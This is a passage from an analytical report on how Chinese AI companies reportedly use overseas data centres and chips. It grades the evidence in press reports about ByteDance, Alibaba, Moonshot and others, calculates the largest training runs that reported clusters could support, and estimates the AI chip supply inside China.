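An estimate of training compute doesn't show which country the chips were in. Evidence about location comes mostly from journalists, officials and the companies, and its quality varies a lot. Some reports describe clusters that were already running, while others describe a plan, a negotiation or one official's belief.

### Six questions to ask about a report

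1. Who is the source, and how would they know? A server supplier knows how many chips it shipped, a data centre operator knows who pays the rent, and an engineer at the developer knows which model ran there. Few people know all of this, so a source can be right about the chips and still be guessing about the model.
2. Which chips, and how many? "Thousands of Nvidia chips" could mean H20s or B200s, and one B200 equals about 15 H20s in H100e. Some reports count servers or racks instead of chips.
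3. Who owns the chips, and who rents them? The answer determines whether the cluster belongs in a count of owned or used compute, and who could cut off access.
4. Are the chips installed, or only planned? Large orders take months to become working clusters, and some never do.
5. Is the cluster for training or for serving users? Companies often say both. Chips that answer questions from users in Singapore contribute nothing to a training run.
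6. What do the parties reply? The exact words matter, because a company can deny one detail and leave the rest of a report standing. Silence means little, since companies often don't respond to reporters.

Finding the original report first helps, because details change as other outlets retell it. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. Tanna and Christy (2026) summarised the story for Reuters in *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* and noted that the plan might not go through. A website that republished their article added a subheading saying that ByteDance had been able to acquire 36,000 B300s. The subheading has the wrong chip and presents a planned rental as a completed purchase.

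Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Several outlets covered the ByteDance deal, but they all relied on the Journal's sources, so their articles count as one report. Reuters said it couldn't immediately verify the Journal's report.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks five kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
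|---|---|---|
| Contracts and filings | Who agreed to pay whom, and for what | The parties may not have carried out the agreement, and documents can be false |
| Company statements | What a company accepts or denies on the record | Companies word them carefully and leave things out |
| Named officials who publish no evidence | What a government believes, perhaps from intelligence | Outsiders can't check the claim, and officials have policies to promote |
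| Anonymous sources | Details that nobody will discuss on the record | Readers can't judge the source's motives or access |
| Inference from trade data | How many chips a country or company buys | The data rarely identifies who uses the chips |

This order is only a starting point. Several people with direct knowledge, speaking separately, can be more convincing than one official's hint. A company's statement is more credible when it hurts the company.

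Documents can be disputed too, but the financing records described in Stan (2026), *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, are an example of good documentary evidence. According to the records, which Bloomberg saw, Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with B300 chips for 432 million yuan (about $65 million). At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips. The records identify the servers' owner (a Beijing company called Lingmeixin, whose website describes it as a drone distributor), the bank that lent it money, and the collateral. The servers were in Qingyang, a city in western China, so they don't count as an overseas cluster.

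Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and that it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin. That could be true, because Lingmeixin used the Moonshot contract as security for a loan of 200 million yuan and so had a reason to show the bank a well-known customer. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records, which could mean that someone corrected a mistake or hid a real deal. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, said they don't do business with the firms involved. Their statements don't contradict the documents, because Lingmeixin had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. On balance, a deal of this kind probably existed, since a bank that lends against a contract has reason to check it.

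Trade data ranks last because it shows so little about who uses the chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* that Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore grew more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025 and reached nearly a quarter of its quarterly revenue. But a billing address shows only where Nvidia sent the invoice. The chips may have gone to another country, and the company using them may be American.

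### Alibaba and ByteDance in Singapore and Malaysia

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. The Irish Times' reprint, *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, attributes the claim to two people with direct knowledge of the matter. They said that training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20.

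The report answers several of the six questions well. The sources were in a position to know, the work was already under way, and the sources specified that it was training. Chinese companies typically leased the data centres from non-Chinese owners, so the compute was Chinese by use but not by ownership. A Singapore-based data centre operator broadly supported the report, saying that companies needed the best chips to train the most advanced models, although operators benefit from advertising this demand. Alibaba and ByteDance didn't respond to the newspaper, and Nvidia declined to comment.

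The article doesn't say how many chips the companies used or name any data centre. The countries are also less certain than they appear, because the two sources spoke of Southeast Asia, and the newspaper separately described a boom in Singapore and Malaysia driven by Chinese demand. "Training" could mean the final run of a flagship model, or smaller runs and experiments, which take up most of a developer's research compute.

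Two other details make the report more credible. The sources named an exception, DeepSeek, which they said trained its models in China on Nvidia chips bought before the export bans took effect. People just repeating a popular theory might not have made that distinction. Industry insiders also said that Chinese companies aren't allowed to take private data out of the country, so customising a model with a Chinese client's data has to happen in China.

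The Financial Times report is good evidence that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models abroad in 2025, but it can't support any estimate of how much compute they used there.

### ByteDance's 36,000 chips with Aolani Cloud

A much more specific report, published by The Wall Street Journal in March 2026, said that Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, planned to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia for ByteDance to use. The supplier was Aivres, which assembles servers with Nvidia chips, and the hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* identifies the systems as racks of 72 chips each. The 36,000 in the headline is therefore the capacity of the planned racks (500 × 72), not a count of installed chips.

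A spokesperson told the Journal that Aolani was operating at the time with about $100 million of hardware, or 4% of the planned cost. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, Aolani had been leasing servers with H100s to ByteDance since February 2025. At roughly $35,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $100 million would buy nearly 3,000 H100s. The planned 36,000 B200s would equal about 83,000 H100e, so counting them as already available to ByteDance would overstate the cluster almost thirtyfold.

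The parties had reportedly made the first payments for the expansion, but Tom's Hardware notes that it wasn't clear who was funding it. These reports don't show how many racks arrived afterwards. According to Faisal, Nvidia halted some sales to Malaysia and three neighbouring countries in November 2026, so any racks Aolani hadn't received by then may never arrive.

Aolani answered the ownership question on the record, saying that its customers don't own the chips or have any claim to them. Nvidia said that export rules allow companies to build and run clouds outside controlled countries, and that it vets its cloud partners before they receive products. The Tom's Hardware headline presents this as confirmation that Nvidia had no objections to the deal, but Nvidia's quoted statements describe general policy and don't mention ByteDance or the number of chips.

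ByteDance reportedly wanted the cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers around the world. The company earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has more than a dozen AI apps, so serving users could take up much of the cluster. The report gives no breakdown between research and serving users.

ByteDance was also reportedly considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. That report describes talks, so it is weaker evidence than the report of the Malaysian plan, and the two clusters shouldn't be added together as if both existed.

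### Oracle in Johor, INF Tech and Tencent

ChinaTalk mentions three other cases in its estimate of China's compute, but says little about each. The largest, a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk calls it the biggest variable in its calculation of remotely accessed compute, meaning that the cluster's size is very uncertain and could be large enough to change the total.

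ChinaTalk includes the Johor cluster in a discussion of facilities that Chinese companies built abroad, which leaves the cluster's ownership unclear. If Oracle owns the chips, ByteDance is a tenant, and Oracle knows exactly how many chips it rents out. But when ChinaTalk asked four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served firms headquartered in China, none would say.

The cluster in Indonesia used by INF Tech, a Chinese AI company, is easier to assess. ChinaTalk gives it a narrower range than the other facilities because, it says, the number of GPUs there has been confirmed. Its article doesn't give the number or say who confirmed it. Even a confirmed number wouldn't answer the fifth question, because INF Tech could use the same chips to train a model or to run one.

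For Tencent, ChinaTalk gives a range for projects across Southeast Asia but names no sites. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has since provided better evidence that access to overseas clusters matters. According to Faisal, Lau told investors in November 2026 that the new US restrictions would limit the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies and slow their next AI models. Companies don't like telling investors about delays, so this statement deserves more weight than a denial would. But Lau was talking about Chinese companies in general, and his remark gives no location or number for Tencent's chips.

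ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use overseas clusters for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader of the newsletter disagreed and is probably right. During training, chips constantly exchange data within the cluster, but little data needs to travel between the cluster and the engineers in China. The Financial Times' sources also said that training abroad was already happening.

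### Moonshot and the Thailand allegation

The best-known allegation about an overseas cluster comes from Michael Kratsios. In a post on 22 July 2026 accusing Moonshot of distillation, he also wrote that the company had acquired servers equipped with GB300s. Quartz quotes him as adding that Moonshot "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models".

Kratsios claimed separately that Moonshot acquired servers, in a place he didn't name, and that it accessed GB300s in Thailand, which could mean renting them. He gave no number of chips, owner, data centre or dates for either claim. He said "likely" because he was inferring the purpose, and he referred to Moonshot's models in general. If Moonshot used chips in Thailand, it could have used them for experiments, post-training or an unreleased model.

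Kratsios published no evidence. He may have had intelligence he couldn't share, and a senior official has some reputation to lose by being wrong, but he was also making a case against Moonshot.

#### How the claim changed

Kratsios did connect K3 to the distillation charge, and reporters soon connected it to the chips as well:

| Account | Its version of the chip claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
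| Kratsios's post | Moonshot accessed GB300s in Thailand, "likely" to train its models | |
| Quartz, opening sentence | Moonshot acquired banned chips to build K3 | K3 replaced "its AI models", and "likely" disappeared |
| OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* | Kratsios stated that Moonshot trained K3 at a data centre in Thailand | The model and the country became one claim |
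| The Next Web, on Moonshot's deal with Alibaba | Moonshot accessed Blackwells via Thailand | The summary presented the allegation as a fact |
| Stan, in November | The White House accused Moonshot of using banned chips to train K3 | K3 was now part of the accusation itself |

Quartz also quotes Kratsios further down, so careful readers could see the difference, but readers of OODA Loop's brief could not. An analyst who relied on the brief would assign all of K3's 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to Thailand on Kratsios's authority, although he didn't say that in the quoted remarks.

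#### What The Information's sources confirmed

About a week after the post, The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reported that Moonshot had trained K3 itself on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. The article says this confirms "part of" Kratsios's statement. Two of the people also said Moonshot was seeking more Blackwells for its next model, K4, which would be significantly larger.

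They confirmed that Moonshot used Blackwells, but their account of where it got them differs from Kratsios's. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* gives more of The Information's reporting. It says that Moonshot turned to two Chinese firms with Blackwells in their data centres, but neither had enough for K3, so Moonshot had to work out how to connect servers in different data centres.

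Those data centres were probably in China. Tom's Hardware says Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls, and chips in Thailand wouldn't have needed Chinese import approval. The servers had eight chips each, which also fits poorly with Kratsios's claim about GB300s. Nvidia sells GB300s mainly in racks of 72, while eight-chip servers usually contain B200s or B300s. The Information's sources therefore support the claim that Moonshot used Blackwells for K3, but they don't confirm the use of GB300s, the purchase of servers or any link to Thailand.

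Both accounts could still be true. Moonshot could have trained K3 mostly in China and used a smaller cluster in Thailand for something else.

#### The 20,000 chips from Alibaba

According to Rooprai's Reuters summary of a Bloomberg story from the end of July, Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips from the older Hopper generation, and these chips provided a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models. The Next Web's account of the same story goes further and says that Moonshot trained K3 on them.

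Alibaba's reply shows why the exact wording of a denial matters. Bloomberg's sources had said the chips were H200s, and an Alibaba spokesperson told Reuters that the alleged supply of H200s to Moonshot was "completely groundless". The Next Web notes that Alibaba didn't deny an arrangement for 20,000 chips and wouldn't say which chips were involved. If they were H800s, the denial and the rest of the report could both be true.

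Alibaba could have these chips in China, or it could be renting them abroad and passing the capacity on to Moonshot, as The Next Web says Chinese cloud companies sometimes do. If they are rented abroad, a search for leases in Moonshot's name would miss them. Wherever they are, 20,000 H800s or H200s could do all of K3's training in about 40 days at 35% utilisation, so K3's size doesn't imply that Moonshot needed chips in Thailand.

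Bloomberg also found the closest thing to outside support for Kratsios's claim. A person familiar with Moonshot said the company had a channel for accessing Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but didn't specify whether it rented or bought them. This makes it more plausible that Moonshot used some Blackwells in the region. However, this is a single anonymous source who spoke after Kratsios's post had spread the idea and didn't mention Thailand or K3.

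Given these reports, Moonshot probably used Blackwells for at least part of K3's training, and it may well have had access to some in Southeast Asia. No published evidence shows that it carried out K3's final run in Thailand, so a compute estimate shouldn't be based on that assumption.

#### The enquiries in Europe

In November 2026, CNBC reported that Moonshot was also looking for chips in Europe. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, it was in talks with at least one data centre there to lease clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs. It wanted them mainly to serve users, and also expressed interest in capacity for training. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, describes the same approach. (Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.)

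The stated purpose is believable, because Moonshot ran out of capacity to serve K3 soon after its launch and put new subscribers on a waiting list. But the report is of talks rather than a contract, so any estimate of what Moonshot has should exclude these 8,000 GPUs. ChinaTalk reports many anecdotes of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for compute, and says that how many neoclouds agree is one of the least understood parts of the problem. Two weeks after CNBC's report, the new US licence rule made agreement less likely.

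### The New York Times count

Individual cases can't show how common such arrangements are. In December 2026, the New York Times tried to measure this using investment filings, trade records and industry research. Faisal reports that the newspaper examined 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. Madata.GR's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek account of the same investigation, gives the same figures and adds that nearly half of the projects with Chinese links had received some American funding.

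The count is useful because it draws on records instead of anonymous claims and covers a whole region. Chinese involvement is common, at 34% of large data centres. The count is a minimum, since some links may be hidden. Madata.GR notes that many investments come from private deals with weaker disclosure requirements. That caveat applies to the American money the Times traced, but private contracts can hide tenants in the same way.

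The count of 29 data centres doesn't show that Chinese companies control 34% of the region's AI chips, because each building counts equally, whatever its size. The count would also be the same whether Chinese customers used a tenth of the capacity in each data centre or nine-tenths. A company with a Chinese shareholder could rent its whole building to an American firm. Faisal's wording also leaves unclear whether the Chinese customers had to be in the building that the Times counted or could be customers of the same builder elsewhere.

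The count also doesn't show that a data centre contains AI chips. Bridge Data Centres opened a facility in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022, when Nvidia had barely begun to sell the H100 and ByteDance needed ordinary servers for TikTok. ByteDance may have added AI chips since then, but an ownership record wouldn't show it.

Faisal says that Chinese companies have used computing power in the region to train AI models, and names ByteDance and Alibaba among the customers. This account agrees with the Financial Times report, but it doesn't show that training takes place at all 29 sites. To estimate compute from the number of sites, an analyst would need to know what chips each site has, what share of them Chinese customers rent, and how those customers use them.

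### The cases compared

| Claim | Source | Size | Use | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Southeast Asia | Two people with direct knowledge, in the Financial Times (The Irish Times) | Not given | Training, and serving overseas customers | The sites, the number of chips, and which training runs took place there |
| ByteDance rents H100s from Aolani in Malaysia | Wall Street Journal (The Decoder) | At most about 3,000, judging by the value of Aolani's hardware in March 2026 | Not given | The number of chips and their use |
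| ByteDance will use a new Aolani cluster in Malaysia | People familiar with the plan, in the Wall Street Journal (Tanna and Christy) | 36,000 B200s planned | Research and serving customers | How many chips Aolani installed, and how much training ByteDance did on them |
| ByteDance is considering a cluster in Indonesia | Wall Street Journal (Tom's Hardware) | More than 7,000 B200s | Not given | Whether the talks led to a deal |
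| ByteDance has a cluster with Oracle in Johor | ChinaTalk | Very uncertain | Not given | The number of chips, who owns them and their use |
| INF Tech uses a cluster in Indonesia | ChinaTalk | Confirmed, according to ChinaTalk, but not stated | Not given | Whether INF Tech trains models there |
| Tencent has projects in Southeast Asia | ChinaTalk | Not given | Not given | The sites, the chips and their use |
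| Moonshot accessed GB300s in Thailand | Michael Kratsios, without published evidence (Quartz) | Not given | "Likely" training | The access itself, its purpose and any connection to K3 |
| Moonshot uses Nvidia chips from Alibaba | People familiar with the matter, in Bloomberg (Rooprai) | About 20,000 Hopper chips | Kimi models | The type of chip, and whether the chips are outside China |
| Moonshot sought chips in Europe | CNBC (Tom's Hardware) | 8,000 or more GPUs | Mainly serving users | Whether anyone agreed to supply them |
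| Many large Southeast Asian data centres have Chinese links | New York Times analysis (Faisal) | At least 29 of 85 data centres | Varies | The number of AI chips, the Chinese share of them, and how much training takes place |

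## Working out what a reported cluster could train

If a report gives the number and type of chips in a cluster, anyone can calculate the largest run the cluster could complete. The formula is the one used to check DeepSeek's figures, except that the analyst now has to assume the utilisation and the number of days:

largest training run ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

The result is an upper limit, because it assumes that one developer uses every chip for a single training run. It does not show how the chips were used.

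### From a cluster to a run

The largest overseas cluster with a reported chip count is the one that Aolani Cloud planned for ByteDance in Malaysia, with about 36,000 B200s. At 35% utilisation for 90 days, the calculation goes:

- 36,000 chips × 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s = 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s at peak speed
- 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 35% = 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s of useful work
- 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s × 7.8 million seconds = 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

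That is ten times the central estimate for Kimi K3's pre-training. It would also be enough to train ByteDance's unfinished 10-trillion-parameter model, which might take 0.6 to 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. But this doesn't show that ByteDance trained the model there, or that the cluster was ever finished.

The number of chips is the input most likely to be badly wrong. With the same assumptions, the roughly 3,000 H100s that Aolani may have been running when the plan became public could do 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just over a third of K3's pre-training compute. The planned cluster's maximum is 27 times higher. The assumed 90-day training run is also fairly long, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 54 days and LongCat 2.0 about 35.

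#### Finding the right chip speed

Nvidia's specifications make it easy to double the answer by accident. Its headline speeds assume sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. As Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, it works only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, so the calculation needs the "dense" speed, which is half the headline figure at 16 bits. Nvidia also gives totals for a whole server or rack. The table converts the totals on its pages for the HGX servers, the GB200 rack and the GB300 rack, in units of 10^15 FLOP/s:

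| Chip | Published 16-bit total | Chips in the total | Published speed per chip | Dense speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 36 | 8 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| B300 | 36 | 8 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| GB200 | 360 | 72 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 360 | 72 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Other sources give matching figures. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists the chip's dense speed as 2.25 × 10^15, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives 2.5 × 10^15 for the GB200 by the table's method. The worst mistake would be to use the highest number on the sheet, the 4-bit speed with sparsity, which is eight times the right figure.

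A report can leave the chip type unclear. News reports call the chips in Aolani's order B200s, but racks of 72 normally contain GB200s. If Aolani's racks contained GB200s, the ceiling would be 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 11% higher than with B200s. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many racks arrived.

### From a run back to a cluster

The same formula gives the number of chips a known run would need. For K3's pre-training, at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, in 60 days on GB300s:

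- 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 5.2 million seconds = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s of useful work
- 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 35% = 8.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s of useful work per chip
- 4.2 × 10^18 ÷ 8.75 × 10^14 = about 4,900 chips

So K3 needed roughly 5,000 GB300s, or 67 racks. Cunningham provides a useful check by starting from the cluster size, calculating that 50,000 GB300s could theoretically finish a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in about five days. That implies 44% utilisation. At 35%, the same run would take just over six days.

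The 5,000 chips cover pre-training only, and reinforcement learning can occupy a cluster for just as long. Reflection, an American developer, used 10,500 GB300s for four weeks to run reinforcement learning on its model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That is about 7 million chip-hours, as many as K3's pre-training would take in this example. Beam's pre-training, on 23.8 trillion tokens with 23.4 billion active parameters, probably took a third as many chip-hours. If Moonshot ran reinforcement learning on a similar scale, it would have needed the same 5,000 chips for another two months, although it could have spread that work over several sites.

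### How much utilisation matters

Both results depend directly on the assumed utilisation:

| Utilisation | Largest run on 36,000 B200s in 90 days (FLOP) | Multiple of K3's pre-training | GB300s needed for K3's pre-training in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 × 10^26 | 5.7 | 8,500 |
| 25% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 7.2 | 6,800 |
| 35% | 2.2 × 10^26 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 45% | 2.8 × 10^26 | 13 | 3,800 |

The low end of this range comes from a real run, Reflection's training of Beam on B300s, which reached about 21% utilisation when the cluster was running steadily and 18% after counting restarts. The high end comes from Nvidia's own tests. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per GB300 and 1,048 trillion per GB200 on DeepSeek-V3's design, which is 49% and 42% of the 16-bit peak. The same software reached 39% and 37% on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

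Nvidia's engineers tuned these tests carefully, and a benchmark doesn't include weeks of failures and restarts. So 35% is a fair assumption for a ceiling, but a tenant in a newly built data centre may achieve closer to 20 to 30%.

For K3, the missing token count matters about as much as utilisation. The model's compute range of 1.2 to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to 2,600 to 8,200 GB300s at 35% utilisation.

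### What one model says about the national total

Pre-training a model like K3 needs only a small part of the capacity that Chinese companies reportedly rent. 5,000 GB300s are equivalent to about 12,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's median estimate of all the compute Chinese companies can access remotely is equivalent to 1,026,000 H100s, so K3's pre-training would occupy just over 1% of it for two months.

Including experiments and failed runs doesn't change the result much. If the final run took a fifth of the compute used to develop K3, the whole programme would need about 10,000 H100e for a year, which is still about 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate.

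Moonshot could therefore have trained K3 whether Chinese companies rent 200,000 H100e abroad or 2 million. We can infer from its release that Moonshot had access to several thousand good chips for a few months, but we learn almost nothing about the other 99% of the supply. Several simultaneous runs of K3's size, or one run of 10^26 FLOP, would be better evidence of the total supply because either would require a much larger share of it.

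A cluster's size also doesn't show what a developer trained on it. K3's pre-training could have run on 5,000 GB300s or on about 12,000 of the 20,000 Hopper chips from Alibaba that The Next Web describes. The calculation can't be used to test Kratsios's claim about Thailand, because the claim didn't include a number of chips.

### Why a real run would be smaller

The formula treats 36,000 chips as one machine that a single developer controls for 90 days. Several things make that unlikely.

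A cloud company may have spread the chips over several buildings or divided them among tenants, and ByteDance wanted some of the Malaysian capacity for serving users. New racks also arrive in batches. If they arrived evenly over the 90 days and each joined the run immediately, the total compute would be half the ceiling.

Network quality also matters, especially for mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are spread over many chips. According to Nvidia's report, the links between servers carry about a tenth as much data as the links inside them. Without careful optimisation, it says, sending tokens to their experts and back can take up to 60% of the training time for a model like DeepSeek-V3. The fast links in a 72-chip rack can connect many more experts than those in an eight-chip server. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which tested eight-chip B300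 servers, notes that some of Nvidia's speeds on racks were higher than its own, though too many other things differed for a fair comparison.

Larger clusters also have more failures. Cunningham notes that one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. That makes it risky to apply a utilisation rate measured on a few hundred chips to a cluster of 36,000.

Modest assumptions about these limits quickly bring the Malaysian ceiling down. The figures below are illustrations, since ByteDance hasn't said how it would use the cluster:

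| Assumption added at each step | Chips in the run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, 90 days, 35% utilisation | 36,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Half the chips serve users | 18,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| The rest are split between two sites, and the run uses one | 9,000 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| The developer can spare them for only 60 days | 9,000 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| Utilisation is 25% | 9,000 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

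A cluster that could in theory train ten K3s in three months might in practice produce one model slightly larger than K3. None of the assumptions in the last row is pessimistic, which is a good reason to call the first row a ceiling whenever it appears in an estimate.

### Whether distance from China prevents training

Very little of a training run's data has to cross a border, so the delay in sending data between countries doesn't rule out large-scale training abroad, contrary to ChinaTalk's claim. If it did, the ceilings above would be irrelevant.

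K3's published design shows how little data has to come from China compared with what the chips exchange with one another. In each of 92 layers, a token's data goes to 16 experts as a list of roughly 3,500 numbers, and each expert returns a list of the same size. The backward pass repeats the exchange. If the experts are all on other chips and each number takes one byte, that comes to about 20 megabytes per token. The token itself takes about four bytes and only has to reach Malaysia once, so the chips exchange about 5 million bytes for every byte of text that arrives from China.

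All that heavy traffic stays in the data centre. The engineers in China send commands and receive progress reports, and a delay of a twentieth of a second in these doesn't affect the run.

The delay would matter if a developer split one run between China and Malaysia. Each training step would involve hundreds of consecutive exchanges, and an extra 30 milliseconds on each would add about 11 seconds to every step. ChinaTalk's claim is therefore a good reason not to add chips in Johor to chips in Beijing when calculating the largest possible run, but it isn't a reason to exclude the Johor cluster.

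#### The hard drives flown to Malaysia

A developer using an overseas cluster also has to get its training data there. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, describe how one Chinese developer did this. In early March 2025, four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where the company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a data centre. Each engineer carried 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

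This Wall Street Journal account relies on unnamed people involved in the plans and on a corporate registry document. Malaysia was still checking it a week after it appeared, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives the capacity as 80 terabytes per drive, or 4.8 petabytes in all. The Journal's wording gives 80 terabytes for all the drives together, or about 1.3 terabytes each, which is an ordinary size for a hard drive.

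The engineers flew because they thought an online transfer could take months. Sending 80 terabytes would take 74 days at 100 megabits per second, but 18 hours at 10 gigabits per second. K3's assumed 35 trillion tokens of text would fill about 140 terabytes, which would take 31 hours to send at the faster speed, and its finished parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Moving data is a nuisance for a small company with a lot of video and a poor connection, but it would hardly stop ByteDance.

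The preparation probably slowed the developer more than the flight did. Its engineers spent over eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left China. A company that works this way can run fewer experiments abroad, even if its chips are as fast as its competitors'.

The same report can be used to estimate a ceiling on the cluster's training compute. If the 300 servers had eight H100s each, which the Journal doesn't report, the cluster could have done about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, twice DeepSeek-V3's compute. But the developer may have trained something far smaller, and the Journal doesn't give the model's size.

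#### Chinese rules on exporting data

Legal limits on data probably matter more than distance, as a reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested. They include the ban on moving private data out of China that insiders described in The Irish Times.

These rules affect some stages of training much more than others. Pre-training relies largely on public text, which a company can copy to Malaysia. Conversations with Chinese users and documents from Chinese clients are most useful in post-training and customisation. A developer can avoid much of the problem by pre-training abroad, then bringing the parameters back to China and training on the sensitive data there. The rules would therefore reduce the use of overseas clusters without preventing the largest runs.

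### Training abroad and serving users at home

Chinese companies call this division of work 外训内推, or "train abroad, infer at home". (Inference means running a finished model.) Several people in the data centre business told the Chinese magazine Caijing (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, 2026) that many AI companies had adopted it as a compromise. These companies put demanding training jobs in overseas data centres and keep inference, which can run on weaker chips, in China. Caijing also quotes experts who say China has plenty of low- and mid-range computing power but too little of the high-end kind that very large models need.

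The Financial Times had reported much the same nine months earlier, when its sources said Chinese companies were turning to domestic chips for inference. Neither article gives the share of training done abroad, and there are exceptions to the pattern. Meituan trained LongCat on domestic chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance also use their overseas sites to serve foreign customers.

This pattern means that a national chip count can be right in total and still give the wrong picture of training capacity. Suppose that a company has 100,000 H100e in China and rents 40,000 abroad, and that it uses 10% of the first group and 70% of the second for training:

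| Location | Total compute (H100e) | Share used for training | Training compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Abroad | 40,000 | 70% | 28,000 |
| Both | 140,000 | 27% | 38,000 |

The rented overseas chips are only 29% of the company's compute but do 74% of its training, so losing them would at first cut training by 74%. The company could then move some domestic chips from inference to training, but H20s and older Ascends would make a poor replacement, and its users would have to wait longer for answers. An analyst who applied the average of 27% to both groups would get the right total but would estimate the initial cut at only 29%.

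## Counting the chips inside China

The AI chips inside China come from three supplies: chips that Chinese companies bought legally from foreign makers, chips that Chinese companies designed themselves, and Nvidia chips that smugglers brought in. ChinaTalk estimated each of them in April 2026:

| Supply | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings and Epoch AI's sales data |
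| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and Epoch AI's data on Huawei |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | A simulation built on indictments and press reports |

The medians add up to about 1.8 million H100e. Adding the ends of the intervals would give 1.1 to 3.0 million, but that range is too wide, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction at once. If their errors are independent, the range is about 1.4 to 2.7 million. Smuggled chips make up only a quarter of the total but cause almost all of the uncertainty at the high end. (None of these figures includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.)

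### Legal imports and domestic chips

Legal imports are the best-documented supply because the sellers, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD, are public companies that disclose their sales. ChinaTalk breaks them down by chip:

| Chip | On sale to China until | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
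| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Varies | 36,000 | 22,000 |

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so total sales of those chips are a good guide to Chinese purchases. It sold the A100 worldwide, and most of the uncertainty comes from guessing China's share of those sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion. Dividing by the H20 count gives about $12,000 a chip, a believable price for a chip with 15% of an H100's speed, so the count is plausible.

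Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic compute. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs (202,000 H100e) and 650,000 of the newer 910Cs (499,000 H100e). Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are so slow that they add only 70,500 H100e. Eight smaller suppliers, including Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin, together contribute about 133,000 H100e. The interval mainly reflects uncertainty about how many H100e each chip equals.

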